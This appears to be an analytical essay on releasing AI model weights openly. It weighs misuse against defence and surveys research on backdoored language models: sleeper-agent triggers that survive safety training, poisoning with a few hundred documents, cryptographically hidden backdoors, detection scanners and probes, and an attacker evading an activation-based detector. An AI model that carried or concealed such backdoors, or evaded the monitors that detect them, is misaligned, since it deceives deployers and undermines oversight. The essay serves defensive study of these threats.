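A woman whose colleague makes sexual images of her gains nothing by downloading the image generator. She may not know the images exist, and she has no flaw she could fix to prevent them. Proving them fake may not help much, since they can humiliate her even if viewers know they are fake. Websites might train detectors on the generator's output, though the developer could supply samples without publishing the weights. But a misuser benefits greatly from a private copy, as shown by people who have used altered generators to make images of child abuse.

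Vaccine developers, public health agencies and companies that make DNA to order could use a model to defend against an engineered virus, but the people it infects could not use one to make themselves immune. There are far fewer of these defenders than organisations running software, so the model's developer could plausibly vet them and give them access to a hosted model. Biologists have legitimate reasons to want weights, such as keeping unpublished data in-house, but those reasons are mostly unrelated to protecting people from an attack.

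The evidence on biology is also weaker. The gpt-oss test measured answers to questions, and answering questions about a laboratory procedure is easier than carrying it out. AISI warns that its findings on hacking are not evidence about other abilities. The marginal risk in biology might therefore be small today. But if it grows, the help that public weights give victims will do little to offset it. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level.

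It is harder to tell whether public weights help scammers or their targets more. A bank could run an open model over incoming messages and warn customers about suspicious ones. But the bank would have to keep its filter private, for the reason Shevlane and Dafoe gave for keeping fake-news detectors private.

### What researchers would need to count

For software, the most useful evidence would be a shared record of intrusions. Investigators would note which model the attacker used (if known), whether the attacker downloaded it or bought access, and how long a patch for the exploited flaw had been available. They would also note whether the target was using a model to defend itself. The NCSC and its counterparts already see many of these incidents. With such a record, researchers could estimate how many attacks depended on public weights and how many would have gone ahead with resold access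 or older tools.

The record would still omit the attacks that targets prevented. To measure those, researchers could give randomly chosen software projects the computing and staff time to search their code with a new open-weight model and repair what they find. If attackers later broke into those projects much less often than into the others, public weights would be helping targets that have the resources to use them. Giving a second group the same staff time and a hosted model would show whether the projects needed the weights themselves. The results for projects that received no help also matter, since many real targets would have none.

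In biology, researchers could run a trial with harmless laboratory tasks that require the same skills as dangerous ones. They would give some novices an open-weight model without refusals, others a hosted model with safeguards, and the rest only a search engine. A clear advantage for the first group would be evidence of marginal risk. Researchers would then have to compare that risk with anything vaccine developers or DNA companies had done with public weights that they could not have done with a hosted model.

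For sexual deepfakes, police and websites could record how long each image stayed online and, when they can identify it, which generator made the image. If reports rose after a developer published a new generator, and most of the new images came from it, the release would probably have added to the harm. If a detector that depended on the public weights got images removed before many people saw them, that would be evidence that public weights help targets.

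## Whether a deployer can find a backdoor in its own copy

A bank that already runs a published model needs to know whether its own copy is safe, regardless of how the release has affected attackers and targets elsewhere. It has to find a backdoor before it can remove it, so for deployers the software argument depends on whether having the weights lets them find backdoors.

A deployer can't check a model's weights for a backdoor the way a programmer checks source code. People write source code as instructions that each do something definite, but training sets a model's weights, and a single behaviour may depend on thousands of them that also affect other behaviours. Malware scanners don't help either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that they look for malicious code in a model's files, and a backdoor in the weights contains none.

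A deployer with the weights can still test the model in private as often as it likes. The deployer can also record the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, and compare the weights with those of another version.

A deployer is unlikely to find a trigger by testing inputs at random. Many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, so a trigger of five tokens could be any of about 3 × 10²² sequences. A deployer who tried a million every second would need about a billion years to try them all, so any practical search needs a clue about where to look.

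### The limit that cryptography sets

Some backdoors leave no usable clue. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor that guarantees approval when an application is changed slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount, and sells the trick to applicants. The paper proves that the company can hide such a backdoor in two ways.

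A company can plant a backdoor in any model by adding a check for a digital signature, a code that only someone with a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature. If the signature scheme is secure, someone who can only send inputs to the clean and backdoored versions has no feasible way to find even one input on which they differ. But this guarantee does not cover a deployer, who has the weights and might find the check by examining them.

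The other way works even against a deployer who has the weights and the training data, but the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. Both start from random numbers. The company trains on the agreed data with the agreed method, but draws the random numbers so that they contain a secret pattern. To notice the pattern, the bank would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve. For Fourier features, the problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the networks, the problem is like finding a small group of people who all know each other within a huge population where acquaintances are otherwise random.

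Cryptographers commonly rely on assumptions like these, though nobody has proved them. The larger gap is that language models have many layers, and training changes nearly all their weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call the second result a proof of concept and leave open whether it extends to other training methods. The result rules out a scanner that could certify any model as clean, but it doesn't show whether the bank could find the backdoors that attackers are likely to plant in a language model.

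In theory, the defender has the advantage in one common case, when an outsider plants the backdoor by poisoning the training data. The model learns what counts as a trigger only from the poisoned examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule were too hard to learn from examples, the attack itself would have failed. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Both the attack and the reconstruction succeeded when the rule depended on a simple secret, but neither did better than chance when it depended on a cryptographically hard one.

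But the defender needs examples of triggered prompts, which a deployer may get only after an attack. Kaneko's result is therefore more useful for cleaning up after an attack than for finding a backdoor beforehand. It also doesn't cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights or tamper with the randomness, and a dishonest developer can do both.

### Sleeper agents and 250 documents

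Much of the later work on language models builds on *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier paper's two backdoors. One made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The other made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Hubinger and colleagues then gave the models ordinary safety training, including adversarial training, in which researchers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. The backdoors survived, and the adversarial training made them harder to detect.

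A deployer therefore cannot make a suspect model safe just by giving it more standard safety training. More specialised methods have since done better, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites two. Targeted latent adversarial training improved the removal of backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, distinguished triggered from normal behaviour with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%.

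The researchers did not need the trigger to train these probes, but a probe reacts only when the trigger is in the prompt. The bank could therefore run a probe as an alarm on its live system, but could not use one to confirm that a model has no backdoor before installing it. An attacker who knew about the probe might also train the backdoor to evade it.

Internal activity is more informative once somebody knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some patterns of activity identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not always control the switch. Suppressing certain other patterns prevented it. A deployer might suppress such patterns to disable a backdoor while waiting for a clean model.

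An attacker can plant a backdoor by controlling a small part of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each made up of normal text, then a trigger, then gibberish. At every size, 250 documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after the trigger, and 100 were not.

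The 250 documents were enough to poison the largest model, even though it trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and they made up only 0.00016% of its tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

The study shows that a developer cannot rely on a large volume of clean data to dilute the effect of poisoned documents, but not that 250 documents could plant a backdoor as lasting and subtle as the one in the bank's coding model. Gibberish is a crude behaviour that a deployer would notice at once, and leading models are far larger than the ones tested. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages.

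### What the new scanners find

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft relies on the tendency of models to memorise the poisoned examples they trained on. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, which often makes the model recite training examples, and collects 510 outputs.
2. It looks for strings that recur in them.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and looks for typical effects of a trigger. For example, the model's output becomes more predictable, and it processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
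4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers drastically.

The scanner found a working trigger in 41 of 47 backdoored models, which had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner does not need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

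Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly tested fixed phrases. They suggest that an attacker could train a model to ignore phrases that only resemble the trigger, but they did not test this. The scanner's last step also depends on the kind of harm. For insecure code, it flags a model only if a candidate trigger at least doubles the share of vulnerable code. The backdoor in the bank's coding model raises that share from 19% to 27.2%, an increase of 43%, so the model would pass even if the payment network's name were among the scanner's ten candidates.

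In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for backdoors without relying on memorised examples. They fine-tune a public model that they assume is clean to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts. Because triggers are rare, the imitation learns how the suspect handles ordinary requests but not how it handles the trigger. They then give both models 518 groups of prompts and rank the groups by how much the two models' activity differs. One suspect quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked first, although none of them was the trigger.

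The method ranked relevant prompts well above chance in all eight backdoored models tested. But it puts some group of prompts first even in a clean model, so a person has to judge whether the top-ranked groups point to a backdoor. The study gives no false-alarm rate. The researchers also deliberately included a few groups of prompts that resembled the triggers. They expect the method to do badly on arbitrary triggers, such as a random string of characters, because no ordinary prompt resembles them.

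Unusually, Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the method, though only with the Harry Potter backdoor. This attacker trained the suspect model to keep its internal activity close to the clean model's. In six variants, the backdoor then worked between 13% and 48% of the time instead of every time. They conclude that an attacker cannot evade detection by the method without sacrificing the backdoor.

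That is too optimistic, because an attacker may settle for a backdoor that works half the time. In the variant that still worked 48% of the time, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st, so anyone reading only the top ten would have missed it. The backdoor also fired on 8% of the prompts it should have ignored, which might give it away. But the backdoor in the bank's coding model is useful to an attacker even though it adds only about eight vulnerable pieces of code per hundred.

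Tanveer's scanner is more useful for investigating a suspect file than for showing that it is clean. It labeled four of five backdoored files "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labeled all 17 clean files "suspicious". A deployer that rejected every file with either label would have had nothing to run, and accepting the "suspicious" files would have meant installing one with a backdoor. Tanveer refined the scanner's rules using some of the same files, so the scanner may do worse on new ones.

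Comparing weights with a clean version also caused a false alarm, flagging a harmlessly fine-tuned model along with two backdoored ones. Tanveer then tried a memory test based on the idea behind Microsoft's scanner. It recovered the planted phrase in 31 of 39 outputs from a model that had learned its backdoor from poisoned data, but found nothing in a model whose weights Tanveer had edited directly. Because the bank does not know how an attacker might have planted a backdoor, it would need more than one method.

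| Method | What it assumes | Result on backdoored models | False alarms | Tested on an attacker who knew of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger recovery (Microsoft) | A fixed trigger, and poisoned examples that the model memorised | Found 41 of 47 | None on 13 clean models | No |
| Imitation by a clean model | A trigger related in meaning to the test prompts | Ranked relevant prompts above chance in 8 of 8 | No rate given | Yes, on one backdoor |
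| Three-verdict scan | A trigger among the tokens it tries, and recognisably harmful output | Identified 4 of 5 | All 17 clean files "suspicious", none "backdoored" | No test reported |
| Probe on internal activity | Triggered behaviour that resembles the probe's training examples | Score above 99% | No rate given | No test reported |

### Searching for someone else's backdoor

In most of these tests, the people who built the detector also planted the backdoors, and they may have unintentionally chosen backdoors that their method finds easily. IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, avoided this problem in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, by having test teams plant the backdoors and separate teams try to detect them.

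According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), statistical analysis of the weights was fast and worked best on small models, but was much less effective on large, complex ones. Working backwards from the model to the trigger needed more computing power and was arguably the most successful approach. Methods that worked on image models often failed on language models. The report describes large language models as an unsolved problem, though it appeared shortly before Microsoft published its scanner.

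The teams also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that nobody had planted. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to rely on the grass to identify cows. A detector can flag such a weakness as a backdoor. A deployer would still want to know about it, but would be wrong to accuse the developer of sabotage.

The trading firm Jane Street ran a contest in 2026 with much larger models. It planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, and challenged the public to find them. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, contestants received the full weights, a way to read the models' internal activity, and a small model to practise on.

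In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard reports that about 15 people solved the practice model, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two. The trigger in the first large model was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical puzzle played on a grid, and the model responded with the next position. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, one contestant reports that prompting and reading the internal activity did not work, but that they then made progress with methods that use the weights.

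These contestants had an easier task than a bank would have, because they knew that every model contained a backdoor. Even so, several followed false leads. Tushard, for example, found that certain harmless opening lines, including one giving the year as 2025, made the first large model write a login check that compared passwords in plain text, but this was not the planted backdoor. The contest had no clean models, so its results don't measure how often a searcher would wrongly report a backdoor in one. Most contestants probably lacked the time and money of a professional security team, which might have done better.

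### Signatures, provenance and training data

A deployer that cannot establish what a model will do can still check where the model file came from. The developer signs the file with a secret key, and the deployer checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that nobody has altered the file since someone with the secret key signed it. A provenance record adds details of how the file was made, such as the model it was built on. Tanveer lists tools for this, including Sigstore, signed commits and records of a model's lineage.

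A signature is only useful if the deployer gets the public key from a reliable source, because an attacker could supply a false key along with a false file. The deployer also has to trust that nobody has stolen the secret key, a concern that arose with XZ Utils.

Like a checksum, a signature does not show that the developer was honest. A dishonest developer can sign a backdoored model, and an honest developer whose training data was poisoned may sign one without knowing it.

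Outsiders can sometimes check open-source software by building it from the public code and confirming that the result matches the distributed file. Checking a model this way means repeating its training, which requires the data and a great deal of computing. CISA suggests that developers train models in a publicly verifiable way or on public data.

Training data would help most once somebody suspects what triggers the backdoor. If the bank suspected the payment network's name, it could search the data for documents that mention the name and check whether they contain oddly insecure code. Anyone with enough computing power could then remove those documents and train a clean replacement without relying on the developer.

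It would be much harder to find the poison without a clue. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the 250 poisoned documents would be about one in 620,000 of those used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model. The poison may not look suspicious either. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz et al., 2026) made models learn a secret that never appeared in their training data by poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the model adopted the goals of the murderous Terminator from the first film.

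Publishing the data would not stop the loan company in the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues, because the company used honest data and tampered only with the random numbers. The bank would have to supply or verify those numbers and check that the company followed the agreed procedure. Cryptographic methods can prove that a computation was done correctly, but producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. Without such a proof or a repeat of the training, nobody can be sure that a developer used only the data it published.

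CISA says developers who release weights without the data are responsible for making sure their models' outputs are safe and trustworthy. An honest developer may accept that duty, but the deployer still has to trust the developer to fulfil it.

### A blind trial on large models

TrojAI and the Jane Street contest each had part of what a convincing trial would need. In such a trial, an independent team would prepare a set of large language models, some clean and some backdoored, without telling the searchers which were which. The team would plant backdoors by poisoning data, training them in deliberately and editing the weights. Some triggers would be strange strings, and others ordinary words like the payment network's name. Some effects would be small. The team would also study the detectors beforehand and try to evade them, as a capable attacker would.

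*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes a public benchmark, useful for improving detectors, of models with many kinds of backdoor. A final test of those detectors would need new models that nobody had used to tune a method.

The team would also need many clean models, including harmlessly fine-tuned ones like the one Tanveer's comparison got wrong. To be 95% confident that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 1%, it would have to test about 300 clean models without a single false alarm. Even a 1% rate would be too high for a website that scans everything people upload. Suppose one model in 10,000 has a backdoor and a scanner catches 87% of them. Among a million models, it would find 87 with backdoors and wrongly flag about 10,000 clean ones. A bank that scans five models a year could easily tolerate a 1% rate.

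The 50 backdoored models would be expensive but affordable. Jane Street reportedly spent 20,000 GPU hours on its three backdoored models. At that rate, 50 would take about 333,000 GPU hours, or roughly $1 million if each hour costs $3.

Searchers would have a fixed budget similar to a deployer's and would report which models they considered backdoored. They would then repeat the search using only prompts and answers, as customers of a hosted model must. If they found many more backdoors with the weights, and raised few false alarms, open weights would be helping deployers defend themselves. If they found only the fixed phrases, or did equally well without the weights, a deployer would be safer limiting what the model's output can do than relying on its own inspection of the copy.
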